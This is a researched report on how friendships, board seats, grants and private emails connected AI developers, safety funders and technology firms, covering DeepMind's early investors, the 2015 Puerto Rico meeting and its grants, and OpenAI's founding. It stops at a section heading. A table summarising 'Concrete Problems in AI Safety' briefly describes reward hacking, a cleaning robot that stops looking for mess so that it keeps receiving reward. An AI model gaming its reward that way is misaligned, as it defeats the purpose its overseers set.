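# Informal networks among AI labs, funders and technology firms, and their influence on the field's priorities

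## Who the actors are and how ties between them can carry influence

Since about 2010, a fairly small number of people have moved among the companies that build the most capable AI systems, the foundations that pay for research into the dangers of those systems, and the technology firms that supply the computing power. Contracts connect some of these people. Many also have informal ties, which are relationships outside any contract or office that can carry influence, such as friendships, marriages, shared houses, unpaid advice and private correspondence. Critics think such ties let a small circle settle what a whole field works on. Defenders reply that a new field has to begin with people who already know and trust one another. The disagreement persists partly because it is much harder to show that a friendship changed anything than to show that it existed.

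### What each group has that the others need

The best-known AI developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. They have the models and the people who can build them, and those people have been scarce enough to hold power of their own. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, telling researchers to "vote with their feet", because there were too few of them and every company wanted them.

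Philanthropic funders can wait a long time for results. The largest in this area is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its funding comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation for years, explained its approach in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 (0.1 × 5,000 = 500), so a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them. Such a funder can back work that will probably fail, or that will take decades to matter. A venture investor can also back long shots but needs a return, and a government has to justify its spending to a wide public.

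Large technology firms have compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Transformer, an AI news outlet, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the coming years, according to its stock market listing filing, as reported in Hindustan Times's *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). No foundation operates on that scale. Philanthropic money makes up little of a large developer's budget today. It mattered more when the companies were young, and it still matters a great deal to the nonprofits and university groups that study AI safety.

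In return, the cloud firms kept roughly 16 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's 2025 sales that passed through their marketplaces, according to a calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Funders have mostly wanted access from developers. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership and only secondarily from the money.

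The groups also overlap. Google owns a developer, rents out compute and holds a large stake in Anthropic. In its filing, Anthropic describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Staff of the US competition regulator, the FTC, studied three such partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic) and by January 2025 had counted more than $20 billion of investment in them. According to the FTC, the cloud firms gained shares of equity and revenue in return, along with certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. When a contract already gives a firm a say in a developer's decisions, a friendship between two executives is at most one of several possible explanations for what the developer does.

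### What there is to influence

A research agenda is the set of problems that a field treats as worth working on, funding and publishing. It emerges informally from what senior people call important, what grantmakers fund and what employers hire for, so a few people who do all three can change it substantially.

An agenda usually rests on a long-term scenario, an account of how advanced AI might arrive, when, who would control it and what would follow. Many of these scenarios centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. A scenario can influence where money goes even if it is wrong. Brown and Michael (2003) observed in *A Sociology of Expectations* that technologies that have yet to prove their value, and need investment in the meantime, get much of their momentum from expectations. In making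 the OpenAI grant, for example, Open Philanthropy reasoned that its work on AI would matter disproportionately if "transformative" AI came within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably be an extraordinarily important organisation.

Two research communities study the possible harms of AI. AI safety research aims to keep advanced systems from causing severe harm, and includes work on alignment (making systems pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. AI ethics research deals with harms such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. The two communities have mostly separate members and funders. The informal ties between funders and developers mostly involve the safety community.

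Much of the money for AI safety has gone to field-building, which means paying for the people, courses, meetings and organisations that make a research field exist. A funder that pays for a training programme, rather than a study that answers one question, helps decide who will be asking research questions ten years later.

Many of the early funders and researchers belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide where money and careers do the most good. It took shape in the late 2000s around charity evaluation. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which evaluates charities, in 2007, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started a giving pledge two years later. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard wrote in 2026 that the movement's main causes are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophes, including those involving AI.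 People's ties to the movement vary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he is not part of it, though many of the people around him are or have been.

Political scientists have a term for a network of this general kind. An epistemic community, as Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined it, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

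- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for judging what counts as knowledge;
- a common policy project.

Haas was explaining why governments agreed on issues such as arms control and the ozone layer. Because officials were uncertain about these problems, they turned to specialists, whose view of the problems then shaped what the officials saw as their own interests.

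Belfield applied the idea to AI researchers and thought it fitted well. It fits the narrower circle of safety funders and researchers less exactly. They shared values and causal beliefs early on, but their expertise was recognised much later. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded their concerns as "very fringe". Unlike Haas's scientists, some members of the circle also run or partly own the companies in question.

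### The channels

Influence can travel between these groups along several routes.

- Family and shared homes: Karnofsky was once Dario Amodei's housemate and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic.
- Advisory roles: in 2017 Amodei and Paul Christiano worked as researchers at OpenAI and were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.
- Board seats: Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of that year's grant.
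- Job moves: Karnofsky went from the funder to Anthropic in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. Christiano left OpenAI, founded a research nonprofit and later became head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards.
- Introductions: a friend put Cari Tuna in touch with Karnofsky, the two met for Sunday brunch, and in 2011 Tuna joined GiveWell's board, a partnership that grew into Open Philanthropy, as told in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason*.
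- Invitation-only meetings: a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to a research agenda and an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed.
- Private letters and drafts: OpenAI's founders argued over its future in emails that became public years later, in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. On a smaller scale, OpenAI staff read Open Philanthropy's account of the 2017 grant before it went out.

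A board seat is a formal office with legal duties and a vote, but it belongs on the list of informal ties because personal trust often decides who gets it and because directors hear things that outsiders do not. A company can also invest heavily without getting access to the board. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has put billions of dollars into Anthropic but has no vote, board seat or observer there.

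In practice, these channels occur together. Open Philanthropy's page on the OpenAI grant discloses a board seat, two advisers, a shared house and an engagement, and it lists "informal relationships" between the two staffs as a point in the grant's favour. If OpenAI's conduct changed afterwards, there would be no obvious way to tell which of these ties had caused the change.

### Why personal ties weigh more in a young field

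Informal networks are ordinary in science. When sociologists began to map them in the 1960s, it was still an open question whether scientists in a specialty formed social groups or merely read one another's papers, as Crane (1989) recalled in *How Scientists Communicate*. It turned out that they did form groups. AI safety was unusual because its first funders had little besides these networks to rely on. In an established discipline, a funder who knows nobody can still look at degrees, journals, citations and review panels' verdicts. The first funders of AI safety had to choose people without such signals because the field had no specialised curriculum, established university programme or record of success, as Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

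The field's speed made this worse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and likened that to three years in other fields. Many researchers therefore post their work on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a community forum, where readers are largely people they already know. Hiring works similarly. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, found people already in the network far easier to assess than strangers, each of whom was "literally a random person from the internet".

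In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky openly defended relying on friends. Karnofsky wrote of living with people who shared an interest in effective altruism, and argued that barring friends from giving advice or seeking grants would shut out some of the opinions Karnofsky valued most. If a few projects account for most of the good a funder does, missing one of them is worse than funding several failures. Karnofsky accepted that relationships bring a "greatly elevated risk" of losing objectivity, and listed precautions: telling decision-makers about connections, looking for the best counter-arguments, and consulting staff who had no such ties.

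The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the friends' ideas being better than a stranger's, and the friends are the ones judging. The results don't include strangers' good ideas that never got a hearing. Campos and Schiff also worry that funders with close ties to AI companies may hesitate to pay for work those companies would find hostile, though they offer this as a possibility and show no case of it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers for the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's internal computations). He might be right, but the surge would look much the same if researchers had simply found the problem interesting.

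The field's youth is also becoming a weaker excuse for funders to rely on people they know, since they have many more ways to assess a stranger in 2026 than they had in 2016. Applications to MATS, a leading training programme for AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and university computer science departments now take the subject seriously.

### From a tie to an effect

Four questions help to keep a documented tie apart from a demonstrated effect.

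1. Is the tie documented, by someone in a position to know?
2. Is the private discussion on record, or only the fact that the people knew each other?
3. What public position or spending followed, and did it come after the contact?
4. Is there evidence that it would have gone otherwise without the tie?

The last is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without a given grant, investment or meeting. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are working on her problem, the effect of funding her is only the difference between what the field learns with her work and what it would have learned from the other ten. The same applies to introductions and dinners. An investor whom a company met through a friend may have made no difference if three others were ready to invest.

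To test whether an expert community had influence, Haas and colleagues compared policymakers' beliefs and behaviour in one country over time, and compared countries where the community was active with countries where it was not. AI offers few such comparisons because there are only a handful of leading developers and nearly all have ties of some kind. That leaves weaker evidence, such as a change of mind that can be dated, a rival offer, or a similar organisation that lacked the tie and acted differently.

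Shared views can also lead to friendships. Karnofsky says the interest in effective altruism came first, and the friendships and shared house followed from it. If people become friends because they already agree, those who fund the same things may only be acting on what each already believed. Agreement between friends is therefore poor evidence of influence, and a case where one of them changed position after talking to the other is much better evidence.

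Each kind of record misleads in a different way. Court exhibits are the most appealing because they contain what people wrote before they knew how things would turn out. But each side in a lawsuit picks the documents that help its case, and the files leave out whatever the participants settled over dinner or by telephone. The person who wrote a striking email may also have taken a different position in many others.

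Voluntary disclosures show only the ties an organisation chooses to publish. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that in August 2017 the organisation generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees, and that it removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect people's privacy. It kept a few that were already public elsewhere or were important to the case for a grant. Staff must still declare relationships internally, and a conflict can lead to an independent review or a recusal, according to Open Philanthropy's guidance on conflicts of interest, but outsiders see little of this process. The 2017 page on OpenAI is therefore unusual in still carrying a disclosure, and the lack of one on a later grant is no evidence that the people involved had no ties. Securities filings are stricter because the law requires them, but they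 cover money and control far better than friendship.

People tend to remember events in ways that suit their interests. A founder who has fallen out with a partner has reason to recall a broken promise, and an early investor has reason to recall foresight, though both may be sincere. Secondhand accounts add further errors. Campos and Schiff, for example, are useful on how funders think, but they describe OpenAI as a subsidiary of Microsoft, which it has never been. A claim is more reliable when a document from the time agrees with a later recollection, and more reliable still if the person recalling it had something to lose by doing so.

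## DeepMind's first investors and the Puerto Rico meeting of 2015

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to Campos and Schiff, it was the first company with the stated mission of building AGI. It met its first investor through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had come to think that AGI might wipe out humanity. In January 2015 the three founders, Yudkowsky and several of DeepMind's early backers met again at a private conference in Puerto Rico, which led to the first formal grant competition for AI safety research. The DeepMind story comes mostly from later recollections. Records of the conference include guest lists, grant lists and one funder's frank estimate of its influence on the grants.

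### Finding an investor

Yudkowsky had started the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to speed up AGI. In 2005 the institute began to work on the dangers instead, after its staff realised that a system far cleverer than people might do them great harm. Its lead donor was Peter Thiel, the venture investor and PayPal co-founder.

Hassabis and Legg went to the United States to raise seed capital. Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky there. The blog Millicosm retells this in *Book Review*, drawing on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Campos and Schiff, citing the journalist Cade Metz, write that Yudkowsky then introduced the founders to Thiel.

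Hassabis, a former child chess prodigy, knew that Thiel loved the game. At a party at Thiel's home, Hassabis remarked that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to a New York Times report cited by Business Insider.

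It is hard to say how much the introduction mattered. Hassabis told the Times that he spent a year preparing for that meeting, so Thiel was probably already his target, and someone that determined might have found another way to reach him. But probably few investors in 2010 would have put millions into an attempt to build AGI. Thiel was already funding an institute whose purpose assumed that AGI was coming, and that shared belief may have helped DeepMind more than the introduction did. If the introduction did make the difference, it helped fund the kind of work Yudkowsky feared.

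Two more people who worried about AI bought shares in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and another MIRI donor, said his fund joined the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, though he is sometimes listed with Thiel as an original backer. Elon Musk also invested, and told CNBC in June 2014 that he did so to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return. A small stake can give an investor information but little control. When Google set out to buy DeepMind, Musk tried to put together a rival offer and failed, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk.

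### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. Hassabis made $136 million from the sale and kept DeepMind in London with a fair amount of autonomy, according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Knowles's (2026) review of Mallaby's biography. The founders also got Google to agree to an ethics and safety board. Suleyman was the most eager of them to push for it, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the same biography.

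The board was a real concession, which the founders won while Google still needed their consent, but little came of it. Google never published the members' names. The board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and seems not to have met again. Musk, who had been an investor in DeepMind and a friend of Google's co-founder Larry Page, took part as one of the people meant to oversee DeepMind. Within months he was helping to start a competitor, OpenAI, partly out of fear of what Google might do with DeepMind, and Hassabis felt double-crossed.

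Hassabis spent several years trying to spin DeepMind out of Google, or at least to let it operate independently. People familiar with the effort have said he thought DeepMind could develop AI responsibly only if it were free of Google's profit motive. Google kept control, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. The founders had written their safety concerns into the terms of a very large acquisition, but there is no public sign that the board ever changed a decision.

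### Page, Musk and the word "specieist"

Musk attributes both his break with Google and OpenAI's existence to an insult from Page at a meeting in 2015. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported Musk's testimony that April in the lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk said he feared that Page, who predicted that AI would bring utopia, wasn't taking the risks seriously. He testified that Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

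The quarrel itself probably happened. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark described hearing Page use the word in an argument with Musk at a party. The book came out well before there was any lawsuit that the story could help win. Tegmark isn't a neutral witness, since Musk was by then the main donor to his institute, but the two accounts agree on the substance.

The date of the quarrel is less certain. Isaacson puts it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, which would make it a possible motive for trying to stop the sale to Google. If it took place in 2015, it came after the sale and just before OpenAI was founded. Perhaps they argued more than once. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, gave the jury a different motive, saying that what Musk ultimately cared about was winning the AI race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial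 vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Musk could have had both motives, and a remark at a party isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

### A closed meeting in San Juan

In 2014, Tegmark, Tallinn and three others had founded the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit run mostly by volunteers. Tallinn alone paid for its first big event, which brought 79 people to San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

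To encourage candid discussion, the organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share another participant's talk or remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They also kept the event quiet until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. All three DeepMind founders sat on the eleven-member scientific organising committee, with Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig.

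The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) show how far the guest list overlapped with the circle around DeepMind. Musk and Tallinn attended, as did two people from Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, though Thiel himself is not listed. At least five people came from MIRI, including Yudkowsky, and Howie Lempel came from Open Philanthropy. Google's guests included its general counsel, Kent Walker, and a research scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI later that year.

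But many guests had no stake in this circle. The programme opened with talks on law and economics. One three-hour session covered how and when someone might build human-level AI, and another covered whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction. Musk, Tallinn, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in the second session, with Legg and Yudkowsky on the panel. Thomas Dietterich, the president of the main American AI society, and economists such as Andrew McAfee took part in other sessions. In the early afternoons the organisers left more than two hours for what the timetable called "free play" and small-group discussion on the beach.

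Slides from many of the talks are public. The conversations aren't, which makes it impossible to find a moment when someone changed their mind. There are only the three results that the institute lists:

- an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which more than 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft;
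- a research-priorities document, on which the institute based its grant programme;
- a $10 million gift from Musk, which the institute announced on 15 January.

The institute says the letter prompted the gift. Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015) quotes a statement by Musk: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". I don't think the letter converted him to that view. He already owned a stake in DeepMind so that he could watch it, and he had endorsed Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, *Superintelligence* (2014), as the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* mentions. More plausibly, he learned from the meeting and the letter that there were established researchers who would take the money and an organisation that could distribute it.

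### Who received the money

Musk's gift covered up to $6 million in the first round, in equal parts over three years. Around 300 researchers and groups applied for a total of $105 million, and on 1 July the Future of Life Institute named 37 winners. The institute's annual report puts the total awarded at $7.1 million, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The individual awards on the published list add up to $6.70 million, about 6% of the amount requested.

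The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would share. The second largest, $342,727, went to Russell for work on aligning AI with human values. Judging by the titles and project descriptions in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, ten awards, with about 37% of the money, were for non-technical work in fields such as law, economics, weapons policy and forecasting. Most of the others were for technical work, such as proving that software is correct, getting machines to explain their decisions, and learning people's preferences from their behaviour.

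The award and guest lists show that at least 14 of the 37 lead recipients had been in San Juan. Their awards came to $3.57 million, or 53% of the total. Three of them (Russell, Selman and Francesca Rossi) had sat on the organising committee. These figures probably overstate how closed the network was, because Bostrom's centre accounts for so much of the money. Without it, people who had attended led 36% of the awards and received 40% of the funds. The organisers had invited people because they were prominent or already working on the subject, which would also have helped them with any competent panel of reviewers.

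Open Philanthropy's actions are better evidence of influence. It added $1,186,000 to the round after finding that $6 million would leave good proposals without funding. According to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), a major reason for considering the grant was the hope that the institute would let a potential funder take more part in choosing proposals. The institute let Dario Amodei, who was already advising Open Philanthropy, join the review panel, where he argued for 11 first-round proposals. Ten advanced to the second round, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's impression was that none of the ten would have advanced without Amodei.

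Open Philanthropy also estimated that about eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to give, though it warned that the panel might have kept some of them anyway by cutting other grants. It isn't clear whether any of the eight were among Amodei's four. If none were, Open Philanthropy and its adviser accounted for up to 12 of the 37 awards, nearly a third, with about a sixth of the money. The story of Thiel's chess party lacks a similar estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

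Open Philanthropy thought this influence was good for the research, but both assessors had been involved in the grant round. Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact during the round. Daniel Dewey had attended the San Juan meeting and helped the institute run the competition before becoming Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the time. After a year, six of the eight projects that had been below the cut-off seemed to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected.

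The assessors also reported weaknesses elsewhere. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers describing their existing work as safety research to get a grant. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

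At the time of the grant, Open Philanthropy also noted that advice that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance had pushed budgets down. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the rounds. This may partly explain why deep learning, the neural-network method behind most of the recent progress in AI, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. There was also friction between the two organizations, because the institute was both a partner in judging proposals and an applicant for Open Philanthropy's money, and because Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong first-round proposals than the institute's figures had led it to expect. Open Philanthropy was still impressed by the institute and later gave it another $100,000 for its general work.

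### From the grants to "Concrete Problems"

In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became one of the field's standard references. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. They described five ways in which a machine-learning system might cause accidents and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. Some of the 2015 grants had funded work on similar problems.

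| Problem | Cleaning-robot example | Closest awards in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route | Daniel Weld, $200,000, on planning systems that avoid harmful side effects |
| Avoiding reward hacking | It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it stops looking | None directly; Russell, $342,727, and Owain Evans, $227,212, on learning what people value |
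| Scalable oversight | Its owner has no time to check every decision | Christiano, $50,000, on systems that act as a human overseer would have wanted |
| Safe exploration | It tries out mopping methods and puts a wet mop in a socket | Dietterich, $200,000, in part, on ruling out unsafe actions first |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory | Dietterich again; Percy Liang, $255,160; Fuxin Li, $121,642, on detecting likely errors |

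The seven awards in the table came to about $1.4 million, a fifth of the total. The matching is rough, and a different reader might add one or two. The paper dealt with only a small part of the work the institute had funded. It left out law, economics and weapons, as well as MIRI's mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason about itself. It covered problems that a machine-learning researcher could start running experiments on, in the area where the grant round had funded little.

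Half of the paper's authors had ties to that grant round. Christiano and Steinhardt had been in San Juan, and each led a project that won an award, though Steinhardt's was for a summer school. Amodei had spent part of 2015 reading the applications. The paper's acknowledgements credit the institute's programme with supporting Christiano, so the grant money helped support the paper. Reading many safety proposals may also have helped Amodei see which problems were workable.

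There is no evidence that the meeting or the grants were necessary for the paper to appear. Christiano was already writing about AI before the meeting, and Google and OpenAI, not the institute, were paying four of the six authors. Three of the six have no visible connection to San Juan. On the available record, one can say at most that the meeting and grants may have made the paper appear sooner or improved it.

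### Did the meeting make safety respectable?

The institute credits the San Juan conference with starting the process that took its cause into the mainstream, and its annual report cites a Washington Post article calling 2015 the year that happened. An alternative explanation is that AI improved, and that researchers would have begun to take the risks seriously even without the conference.

One sequence of events supports the institute. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to the institute's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy reported this in its 2017 update and concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over government funders than it had thought. It also suspected that the grants were linked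 to a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific information to confirm this.

The number of applications is weaker evidence. Hundreds of researchers were willing to put their names to a safety proposal within months of the letter, which might have embarrassed some of them a few years earlier. But money was on offer, and some applicants may only have relabelled their work. By late 2016 the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Those figures measure activity, and Open Philanthropy was unsure how much the field's standing had improved or how much the grants had contributed to any improvement.

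Progress in AI had also made the meeting easier to convene. Neural networks had made a startling advance in image recognition in 2012, and Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind, which had almost no products. By January 2015, the meeting's subject was respectable enough for Google's general counsel to attend.

Horvitz and Selman, two of the San Juan organisers, had chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the American AI society in 2008–09. That panel also brought senior researchers together in private, but it led to no grant programme and no new field. AI was much more capable by 2015, which fits the rival explanation, but by then there was also a donor with $10 million. Comparing the two meetings therefore can't separate the effect of better technology from the effect of money.

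Later events suggest that the meeting had a limited effect on most academics' views of AI safety. David Krueger remembers them treating the subject as fringe until quite recently, and applications to MATS surged after chatbots had shown the public what AI could do. The meeting probably made it easier for some senior academics to lend their names to the subject and for a few dozen researchers to accept safety funding, several years before most of their colleagues were interested. Open Philanthropy judged that its $1,186,000 contribution to the grant round had probably added little to the field's legitimacy, because the round would have gone ahead without it.

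## The founding of OpenAI: private emails and public promises

Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, were both guests in San Juan in January 2015. By December they had started OpenAI with Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator (YC), and Greg Brockman, who had recently left the payments company Stripe. Much of what the founders wrote to one another up to 2018 is public because they fell out. Some of it was released as exhibits in Musk v. Altman. OpenAI published more in its own defence, first in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), in March, and again in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), in December. The worry that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would build AGI first and alone recurs throughout the emails.

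### From an email to a dinner

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", in which case it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, staff would earn start-up-like rewards if the project worked, and it would support regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

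A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed and seemingly safest version of the future. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. Musk replied "Agree on all". The published emails don't show whether Altman asked the other three, and none of them appears in the lab's announcement.

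These dates suggest that Musk agreed to Altman's plan before his quarrel with Larry Page, which one popular story treats as the origin of OpenAI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If that date is right, the quarrel may have made Musk more determined, but it can't be why he first agreed.

Altman was also talking to Brockman, who recalls in *My path to OpenAI* that he asked Altman for career advice before leaving Stripe and heard that YC was thinking of starting an AI lab. To learn the field, Brockman turned to two friends who worked in it, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, and got back in touch with two college friends, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. All four later wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two others.

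That summer Altman arranged a dinner in Menlo Park. In one post, Brockman lists Amodei, Olah, Christiano, Sutskever, Musk, Altman and "a few others" as present, and implies that the dinner was in July. In another, he names only Musk, Altman, Sutskever and himself, mentions a handful of others, and dates the dinner to August. It is likely, but not quite certain, that Amodei, Olah and Christiano were there.

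The guests discussed how far off human-level AI was and what sort of organisation could make it beneficial. By Brockman's account, they thought the organisation had to be a nonprofit, so that nothing would compete with its mission, and had to do leading research, which meant hiring the best people away from rich companies. They decided that this was "not obviously impossible". Altman drove Brockman home, and Brockman offered to work on the project full time.

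Brockman doesn't mention Google in his account of the dinner. Altman brought it up in his first email to Elon Musk, but Musk had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and Altman may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade him.

### Writing the announcement

By 20 November the plan was for "YC AI", a Delaware nonprofit with Altman, Musk and Sutskever on its board. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected that this sounded like a YC subsidiary, and thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. Two days later, he told Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wrote that they should announce $1 billion, and that he would cover whatever nobody else provided.

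Musk got the independence and the $1 billion funding commitment he wanted for OpenAI, but not the company structure he proposed. His influence on the first two points is unusually easy to show because the earlier plan, his objection and the result are all on record.

On 8 December Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs, commenting that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. He wrote of spreading AI widely, as an extension of individual human wills, so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". Altman's shorter version warned against AI "concentrated in the hands of the few". *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), published three days later, kept Musk's reference to human wills but left out Altman's warning about "the few". It did not name Google or DeepMind. OpenAI wrote only that, once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a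 leading lab that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

The word "safely" has since disappeared from the announcement on OpenAI's website. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text for the Future of Life Institute on the day it was published, and in that copy OpenAI wants AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". It isn't clear who removed the word, or when. Removing it doesn't obviously help OpenAI, which has since argued that it never promised to share everything, so the change may have been an accident.

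Fear of DeepMind had its most direct effect on pay. On the morning of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and asked to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had definitely agreed to join, and offered to call anyone who was wavering. OpenAI had first offered its founding staff $175,000 each. The day after the announcement, it raised each offer by $100,000 and asked them to personally promise to ignore all counteroffers.

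When Brockman asked in February 2016 how much to offer the next recruits, Musk told him to go higher. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His fear of DeepMind probably explains his urgency better than it explains the size of the salaries, since any new lab would have had to outbid Google and Facebook for the same few people.

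### A billion dollars pledged, $38 million given

The announcement listed nine donors: Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of YC, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology firm Infosys, and YC's research arm. Together they had "committed $1 billion", of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. These commitments were pledges to donate, though *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that technology giants had banded together to "invest" the money. Most of the billion never reached the nonprofit.

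In its March 2024 post, OpenAI said that Musk had given the nonprofit under $45 million and that everyone else together had given over $90 million. Coverage of the trial, such as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), puts Musk's contribution at $38 million. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) adds that he gave it through an intermediary. Some accounts, including academic ones, confuse the group's pledge with Musk's gift, which was less than 4% of the amount pledged.

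By OpenAI's figures, Musk gave less than a third of the donations, though he may well have given most of the money in the first year or two. He claimed a larger share in October 2022, when he texted Altman that he had provided almost all of the "seed" and "A" rounds and most of the "B" round, using terms for investment in a company. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 could make up as much as a third of what donors other than Musk gave.

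### "Less open"

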